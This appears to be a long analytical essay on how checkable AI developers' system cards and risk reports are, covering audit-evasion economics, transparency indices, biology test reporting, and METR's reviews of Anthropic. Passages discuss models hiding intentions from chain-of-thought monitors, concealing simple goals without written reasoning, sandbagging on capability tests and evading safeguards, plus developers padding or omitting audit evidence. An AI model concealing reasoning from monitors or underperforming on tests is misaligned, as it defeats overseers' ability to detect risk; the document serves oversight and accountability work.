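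In the model, disclosure backfires when fines are small and explainability helps auditors a great deal but does little to make compliance cheaper. If explainability doesn't help auditors at all, disclosure always leads to clearer algorithms and better compliance. A regulator could avoid the problem by credibly promising not to pursue the easiest targets, but that promise is hard to keep when auditing those targets does the most good.

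The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency" towards the people the system evaluates. Lambin and Raizonville's result concerns regulators, so withholding the information from the public wouldn't prevent it.

AI developers may face a similar problem even without a regulator. Constantin's headline about 133 million contractor chats came from Anthropic's own risk report, and a developer that had published less would probably have avoided the story. This gives developers a clear incentive to publish less, though one case doesn't show that they act on it.

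### Older work on avoiding detection

Economists studied firms that hide from inspectors long before algorithms became a concern. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine may not be best if offenders can spend money to avoid being caught, because that spending is a cost to society and a higher fine can increase it. An influential earlier argument had favored the highest possible fines, since raising a fine costs the government almost nothing.

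*Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) applied the idea to pollution. Heyes describes factories that set up "sanitised areas", parts of the plant that exist only for inspectors to look at. A US factory could also buy the land around it, because federal inspectors had to begin with remote sensors outside the fence, and these might be less accurate from further away. A large chemical company fought the use of aerial photography up to the Supreme Court. Heyes presents these cases as anecdotes, so they show that firms do hide from inspectors but not how often.

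In his model, a firm decides how much care to take against accidental pollution and how much to spend on being hard to inspect. If thoroughness makes concealment less effective, more thorough inspections always lead to more care and less concealment. More frequent inspections can lead to less care and more concealment.

Suppose a factory has 20 outlets and a 50 percent chance that one of them will break the rules. Extra care costs 45 and reduces this chance to 40 percent. Adding 30 dummy outlets costs 200. An inspector tests one outlet at random on each visit and fines the factory 10,000 each time she finds a violation. The table gives the factory's total expected cost for these invented numbers.

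| Factory's choice | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 500 |
| Extra care | **245** | 445 |
| Dummy outlets | 300 | **400** |
| Both | 325 | 405 |

The factory takes extra care if the inspector visits once, but if the inspector visits twice, it builds dummy outlets and stops taking extra care, because each violation is much less likely to lead to a penalty. Doubling the inspections therefore raises the chance of a violation from 40 to 50 percent. If the inspector instead made one visit and tested every outlet, the dummies would be useless and the factory would take extra care.

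Similarly, an auditor who samples claims from a risk report is less likely to pick the weak one if the developer adds dozens of sound claims that are quick to verify, even though no single check takes longer.

Heyes also explains why an inspection policy might work at first and then become less effective. A factory can take more care immediately, but how easy it is to inspect depends on equipment that it replaces only every few years. The early improvement may therefore shrink as the firm installs equipment that is harder to inspect. An AI developer can probably change its record-keeping much faster than a factory can replace its machinery, so any early improvement could fade sooner.

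### Effort where the audit can see it

A developer can also exploit gaps in an audit that it did not create. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies audits that use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. The auditor divides a limited "privacy budget" among the statistics, and a larger share makes a statistic more accurate. She also decides which results to follow up. The developer sees her plan and puts more work into reducing the harms she is likely to notice.

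In one example, three harms are equal in size, but the first matters three times as much to the public as either of the others. If the auditor divides her budget and follow-up equally, the developer works equally on all three, and about 84 percent of each harm remains. If she concentrates on the first, 69 percent of it remains, along with 95 percent of each of the others. Compared with dividing equally, concentrating on the first harm reduces the total remaining harm by about 5 percent when the harms are weighted by importance, but increases the unweighted total by 3 percent.

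Here the developer's response helps the public because the auditor has directed that response at the right harm. When two harms are equally important and the budget for reducing them is fixed, uneven visibility makes the outcome worse, because the developer does too much about the visible harm, where further effort achieves little, and too little about the other. Burnat and Davidson prove this for a simple case, using a measure that gives harm more weight the harder it is to see. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether real developers respond to audit plans in this way.

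*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes a similar point about law. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and organisations that build or use AI systems for important decisions as its agents. These organisations may put too little effort into good decisions, or concentrate on the errors that people are most likely to blame them for, and secrecy then hides the result.

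One example is PredPol, a crime-prediction program for which studies put the share of false positives above 99 percent. Police departments would complain if the program missed a crime, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say. The developer of a large AI model may face similar pressure over its safety filters. Customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless request, but a dangerous request that gets through may go unnoticed.

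Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a transparent system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these reasons are sometimes good, but they don't want organisations to decide for themselves when they are. Their solution begins with an "error profile", which shows how often a system wrongly grants or denies something, and to which groups. An overall error rate of 10 percent, for example, could hide error rates of 3 percent for one group and 35 percent for another. Publishing these figures reveals little about how the system works. If they look suspicious, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more.

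This is a practical way to separate honest secrecy from self-serving secrecy, but it depends on knowing which decisions were wrong. A lender can eventually see which borrowers repaid, but no comparable record exists for the claim that a model couldn't help to design a new weapon. An error profile would therefore be more useful for auditing a developer's filters than its claims about dangerous capabilities.

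### Predictions that differ from signal-jamming

Unlike the monopolist in Ellison and Wolitzky's models, Lambin and Raizonville's firm can gain from opacity without competitors, because it faces an audit that might catch it. A developer that pads every check doesn't need rivals either, but it gains only if the auditor stops early. Weakening the audit helps the developer even if the auditor finishes it.

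The course of an audit could therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If a developer is trying to exhaust the auditor, she should run out of time before she has checked every claim. If the developer is trying to weaken the audit, she may finish on schedule, report nothing wrong and be contradicted by later events. Her checks could even be quick, because a developer that keeps no logs of how its staff use a model can tell her so in a minute.

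The explanations also differ on which firms obfuscate. Shops in the signal-jamming model obfuscate even though they have no wrongdoing to hide. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, a firm that is certain to comply has no reason to obfuscate, but only because audits in the model never lead to a wrongful conviction.

Without audits or fines, the firm in Lambin and Raizonville's model stays at its natural level of explainability, whereas shops in the signal-jamming model obfuscate even without a regulator. Many reviews of AI developers, such as METR's review of the August risk report, are voluntary and carry no fine. For such a review, F would have to stand for lost customers, a delayed release or the threat of stricter laws. If these are small, this explanation predicts little deliberate opacity.

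Finally, opacity in Lambin and Raizonville's model also hurts the firm, because an algorithm that the regulator can't understand is harder for the firm to correct. This should discourage developers from making their models or internal records obscure. It discourages obscure system cards much less, since a developer can keep clear records for its own staff and publish a confusing account of them. A clearer card then saves the developer almost nothing in compliance costs, and without that saving even the firm facing a fine of 50 in the example would obfuscate.

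## How checkable published system cards are

Signal-jamming and the wish to weaken an audit could each explain why a developer keeps its documents hard to check. Several groups have tried to measure how hard the documents actually are to check, but nearly all of them recorded whether information was present, not how long a reader would need to verify a claim. Their scores are therefore better evidence that developers leave information out than that they make it hard to verify.

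### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, on which companies build other products.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest the model itself and what happens once people use it.

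The companies fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

The drop from 58 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and two of those came last. Several indicators also became stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The 2024 scores were unusually high as well. That year the companies wrote reports for the index, in which they disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's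 *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the index team compiled the other six. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points even though it wrote its own report. Mistral lost 37, but the index team had to compile its report. The other drops Wan and colleagues list are 14 points at OpenAI, 6 at Google, 5 at Anthropic and 2 at Amazon. Stricter indicators alone could explain the smallest of these. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), therefore fits Meta and Mistral much better than Amazon.

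A company can also earn many of the 100 points for disclosures that have little to do with checking a safety claim, such as its energy use or how it pays data workers. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish safety test results but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

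The index gives a rough idea of how much work a search takes. The team spent a year on it, including long exchanges with the companies. AI agents helped find information, but people still had to review every item the agents retrieved.

A much cheaper method, costing less than $3 in total, produced very different scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to search the web for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then classified each topic, by majority vote, as covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations and critical risks together made up 45 percent of the score.

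The largest losses were 148 points on tests for deception, 124 on tests for hallucination (making things up) and 116 on tests for child safety. Each of these topics was worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. The ranking depends partly on the weights, because the models could lose at most 100 points on a topic worth 2 points, such as flattery of users.

xAI scored about 80 percent on this measure, among the best of the providers, but had scored 14 out of 100 on the index. The index score was based on Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of Grok 4.1, so some of the gap may reflect improvement. But Campsie and colleagues found no extensive documentation for any Grok model before Grok 4.6, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 80 percent. More likely, the scores differ because providers earn credit in the Atlas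 for discussing a topic in detail anywhere on the web, while the index requires them to disclose particular facts. Neither score measures whether a reader could confirm what the company wrote.

Mamirov and colleagues' most useful finding for search costs came from a different sample, which included 100 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about evaluation under 52. A reader who has learned where one developer puts its test settings still has to search for them in another developer's card. Developers need not have intended this, since it happens whenever they each choose their own headings.

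### How developers report a biology test

A reader who wants to check one dangerous-capability claim needs much more specific information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Its authors came from several organisations, including METR, SecureBio and GovAI.

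| Category | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test bears on, the result that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, how testers drew out its ability |
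| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, any notable disagreement |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

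In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

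| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

If each criterion is scored by the report that did best on it, the three companies together fully satisfied eight of the 23 criteria and partially satisfied another eight. A developer could therefore have improved a lot by copying its competitors. No report met the other seven criteria. In particular, none included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have led to a different conclusion.

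These scores have several weaknesses. Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, all published before the standard existed. They had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Counting criteria weights them equally, so a report loses as much for leaving out the number of questions as for leaving out the elicitation. But these reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some companies had published too little to compare, and some had published no report for their flagship model.

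When a system card omits the number of questions in a benchmark or the scores of human experts, readers can often find them in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This might take a few minutes for each test, which the developer could have saved every reader by adding a sentence. If the card doesn't describe the elicitation, readers can't look it up, because only the developer has that information.

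### From test scores to a safety conclusion

Even complete test results don't establish that a model is safe unless the developer explains why the results support that conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' evaluation reports did not support their safety conclusions. The reports that Reed and colleagues examined contain two good examples of this explanation missing.

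Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. The scores had risen somewhat, as anyone would expect of a new model. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The model could still be fairly safe, for example if making a weapon depends mainly on hands-on skills that no written test measures. But that claim needs its own evidence, and a reader who saw only the comparison with older models wouldn't know it was needed.

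For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, so readers could see which ones the model had passed, but it didn't state how the results combined into an overall judgement. If a model passed four of six thresholds, one reader might think that was enough to call it dangerous, while another might think the two it failed were the ones that mattered. Neither reader could show that Anthropic had applied its own standard wrongly.

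Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole rather than follow a rigid formula. Tests are imperfect, and a threshold set months earlier may seem ill-chosen once the results are in. As a compromise, they suggest that developers publish in advance an example of the evidence that would indicate a substantially higher risk, but remain free to change their minds. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" of this kind for internal use.

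The companies' more recent documents are better in some respects. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic separates the automated biology tests for known weapons from those for novel ones, so a reader can see which conclusion each test is meant to support. It also admits that its decision on novel weapons was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. OpenAI has become clearer about what crossing a threshold means. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra explains that the model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

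Readers have less need to check that kind of statement, since a company that admits its model is dangerous is not asking anyone to trust its safety. The harder cases are those in which a developer concludes that a model falls short of a threshold, and there the missing step remains. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, reports an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biology and chemistry tasks:

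- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it. A reader can't tell whether 30 working days would have been enough, or whether the feasibility score also had to rise. This card has the human comparison that Gemini 2.5 Pro's report lacked, but its conclusion is still hard to test.

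### Obstacles in current cards

The gaps in published cards differ in whether a patient reader can get past them.

| Obstacle | Example | Does more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | What Claude Fable 5 learned from | No |
| No stated threshold | The result that would have put Mythos 5.2 in a higher category | No |
| Weak or undescribed elicitation | The full procedure for any biology benchmark in the three 2025 reports | Only if she can run a similar test |
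| Settings that prevent comparison | Scores from two versions of the same test | Often |
| Length | The 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| No document | Flagship models that some companies released without a report in 2025 | No |

Length and confusing settings are the clearest candidates for obfuscation, while missing facts, thresholds and documents are omissions. The index and STREAM mostly measure omissions, which the signal-jamming model doesn't cover because it assumes a buyer always learns the price if she waits long enough.

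Anthropic describes Fable 5's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It names its web crawler and explains which pages the crawler avoids, but doesn't say what share of the data came from each source. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the release, also lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. How much these omissions matter depends on the safety claim. A reader can judge a refusal test without the parameter count, but needs to know about the training data to rule out that the model had already seen the test questions.

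**Elicitation.** Outside testers sometimes describe their conditions more clearly than the developers do. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio says it tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model outscored human experts on every test of knowledge, but SecureBio found the results of its longer, task-based tests less conclusive. The dates show that the testers had only a week, which is one possible reason.

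A small change in a test's settings can hide a large change in ability. OpenAI's o3 card included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory work. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that on that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Someone who read only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

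OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so the comparison was misleading even though nobody had hidden anything. A knowledgeable reader could have worked out what was wrong only after somebody had retested both models.

Developers also misreport their own test settings. Two weeks after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected its description of a computer-aided design test. The card had described a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic produced the published scores. Anyone trying to reproduce those scores in the meantime would have used the wrong grading and not known why the results differed. Anthropic had earlier corrected the effort level (roughly, how much the model reasons before answering) it reported for the best result on another test.

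The most important correction concerned the main conclusion on misalignment. Until June 25, the summary of the Fable 5 card rated this risk as "low", while the full analysis 50 pages later rated it as "very low". The error made the model look riskier, not safer, but people who read only the summary still got the wrong rating.

A card may also change because the tests do. OpenAI (2026) publishes the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page. On September 22, about three weeks after the release, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. These results help readers compare Astra with later models. A reader who uses the earlier scores from the main text instead may mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

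A mistake can also carry over from one card to the next. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its conclusion about alignment risk partly on its earlier rating of Fable 5, so an error in that rating would also undermine the conclusion about Opus 5.

### The effect of length

The system card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card's table of contents fills seven pages.

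| Part of the Fable 5 card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Summary, corrections, contents and introduction | 14 |
| Risks covered by Anthropic's scaling policy | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 11 |
| Alignment | 119 |
| Model welfare | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |
| Appendix | 13 |

A system card's total length is a poor guide to how long a particular check will take, because few readers need all of it. Someone who wants to check the claim about biological and chemical weapons can start with 16 of the 42 pages on the scaling policy. A customer choosing a coding assistant can go straight to the pages on capabilities.

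Some of the length also makes the card easier to check. Anthropic spends 36 pages of the alignment part on how far readers should trust the rest of the assessment. These pages cover whether the model recognised that it was being tested, whether it might have deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how easily it could evade safeguards. A developer could shorten its card by leaving this out, but readers would then have no way to answer these questions.

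Full reporting on one subject wouldn't take up much space. Suppose a developer ran ten biology benchmarks and needed 50 words to satisfy each STREAM criterion. Eighteen criteria would apply to each benchmark and five to the whole report, so the report would be 9,250 words long and take about 40 minutes to read. That is less than a third of the length of the average system card in the collection by Campsie and colleagues. But if the developer covered cybersecurity, alignment and several other subjects in the same detail, the card would soon be too long for most people to read before the next one came out.

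Readers with limited time tend to concentrate on what is new, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* does with a later card of more than 200 pages. So if nobody catches a weak argument the first time, readers become less likely to notice it each time the developer repeats it.

Length also makes omissions harder to establish. A reader who goes through a 319-page card in order will find a fact that could be on any page after about 160 pages on average, but she has to read all 319 to be sure that a fact is missing. A word search is much faster, but it works only if she knows what the developer calls what she is looking for, and the headings that Mamirov and colleagues collected suggest that she often won't. A reviewer therefore has to do more work to state publicly that a developer never set a threshold than to quote a threshold and dispute it.

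## What outside reviewers found when given private evidence

Readers who can't find a threshold or a description of the elicitation in a system card have to guess whether the gap matters, but a reviewer with private access can sometimes find out. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents and a separate assessment of how much the company's research was speeding up. METR's staff saw nonpublic material each time, so they could judge how fair a picture the public had been getting.

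### The pilot report of 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, and published it about ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has an unusually detailed appendix on how the two organizations worked together.

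Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 had not reached a certain autonomy threshold. METR then sent a checklist of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one with a brief explanation. Two of the assumptions were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that the model had no surprising features that would make it substantially more capable than METR knew. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

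The answers led METR to ask further questions in five areas, and its questions in one area led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its written reasoning much less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

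METR still thought Anthropic was too confident about this. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR pointed out that a model might not need written reasoning to conceal a simple goal. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had determined the complexity required for sabotage. METR thought sabotaging the company's safety research might conceivably be within reach of existing models if the company took no precautions.

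METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before publication, so the public got a better report than the one METR first received.

Anthropic had redacted some technical details about its training methods, its filtering of training data, the differences between successive models, and the state of its internal research. It said this was to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the redacted passages and that publishing the passages would have had little or no public benefit. Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing was missing elsewhere.

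Two of the redacted facts did matter to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model, and the other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it. METR itself couldn't directly verify the computing estimate.

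METR warned that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that METR's practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For example, METR learned of the error in Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought only because Anthropic went back and checked. If Anthropic had repeated that the pressure was negligible, METR's main safeguard would have been its interviews with employees who had not seen the official answers. Anthropic had invited volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR was free to contact others privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

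### Two reviews in spring 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received the five redacted passages, answers to the two dozen or more questions it asked, and a draft of another internal review. METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

Anthropic gave much the same reasons for redacting as before, but worded the commercial one more carefully. It applied only if disclosure would reveal sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit." The company also let its technical employees read the redacted text, and asked every reviewer, internal or external, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. An employee could object if she thought a redaction merely hid bad news, although she would be objecting to her own employer.

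METR wrote separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version (METR, 2026), so for a few weeks the public had an older version than METR did.

In May, METR (2026) reached a much less favourable verdict on one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey used as evidence. Anthropic had given METR the survey's questions, the results of its internal monitoring and another internal review. The questions were especially useful because a reader who sees only a survey's result can't tell whether a poorly worded question produced it.

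METR also reused the redacted passages and the answers it had obtained for the March review. A reviewer who returns to the same company therefore starts with part of the work done. Such a reviewer is also harder to mislead with a slow check, as is a customer who has read several cards.

Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account. METR (2026) recommended that people read the first review. If METR had published only the second, readers of the improved section might never have learned that Anthropic had originally based its conclusion on an inadequate argument.

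### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report covered February to July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on its best tests.

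Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading all this, because much of it was alarming and the company didn't have to publish it. His one caveat was that this opinion assumed Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it." Public readers can't test that assumption, but METR could for two parts of the report.

Outside review of the section on misalignment was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report because they had agreed to the review before Anthropic began offering outside evaluators more access. In response to feedback from Anthropic, they made small changes to the wording and improved one point of method, but they didn't change any conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the report's methodology. A reviewer who sees only the internal version can judge whether its argument holds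 together but can't discover evidence that the company left out of both versions.

METR had far more information on the section about automated research, and it found a real difference between the public and private texts. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

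The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right. But a reader could easily have imagined a speedup factor of 1.3, and the rest of the document wouldn't have corrected her because it didn't include the estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a news story published the same day, repeated that the work was not yet moving twice as fast. Leaving out the estimate was a clear omission that made the public picture less worrying than the private one on the question the section was about.

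METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much as with the pilot report, a reviewer with private access accepted the overall risk rating but doubted a narrower claim.

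### The assessment of research acceleration

METR published its review of that section on November 5 together with a larger report, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, METR gathered its own evidence instead of commenting on an argument Anthropic had written.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

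Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If so, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

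Readers can see some of the evidence, including an index in which Anthropic combines many benchmarks. Its scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index alone therefore can't show whether the rate of progress has barely risen or nearly tripled. Readers also learn that employees voting by emoji in informal polls said, on average, that AI made their own work 12 times faster. METR regarded this as very loose evidence.

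Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the central conclusions that no bottleneck has been observed. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The conclusion about bottlenecks matters a great deal to anyone forecasting the next year, but readers can't see the details they would need to check it.

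Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had found the redactions in the pilot report reasonable, but this time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

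The reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research could help a competitor. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference from the reason alone. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

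### Terms of access

Anthropic had various rights over METR's text, and these rights say little about how much the public ended up losing.

| Review | Anthropic's right | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | To review the text before publication | Changed nothing |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | To veto or redact the review | Redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | To redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

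Anthropic's strongest right was the veto, which it didn't use. The subject of the review probably mattered more, because an assessment of how quickly a company is improving its models contains far more secrets than a critique of a finished argument.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was more like the pilot report. Writing for METR, Sato listed three redactions: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions.

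METR obtained more independence for a study of several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, and none of them had the right to approve the report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR also wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence METR might disclose but had no editorial control. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements but cautioned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

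In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information instead and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis.

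Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a financial auditor with ties like METR's would probably have to step aside.

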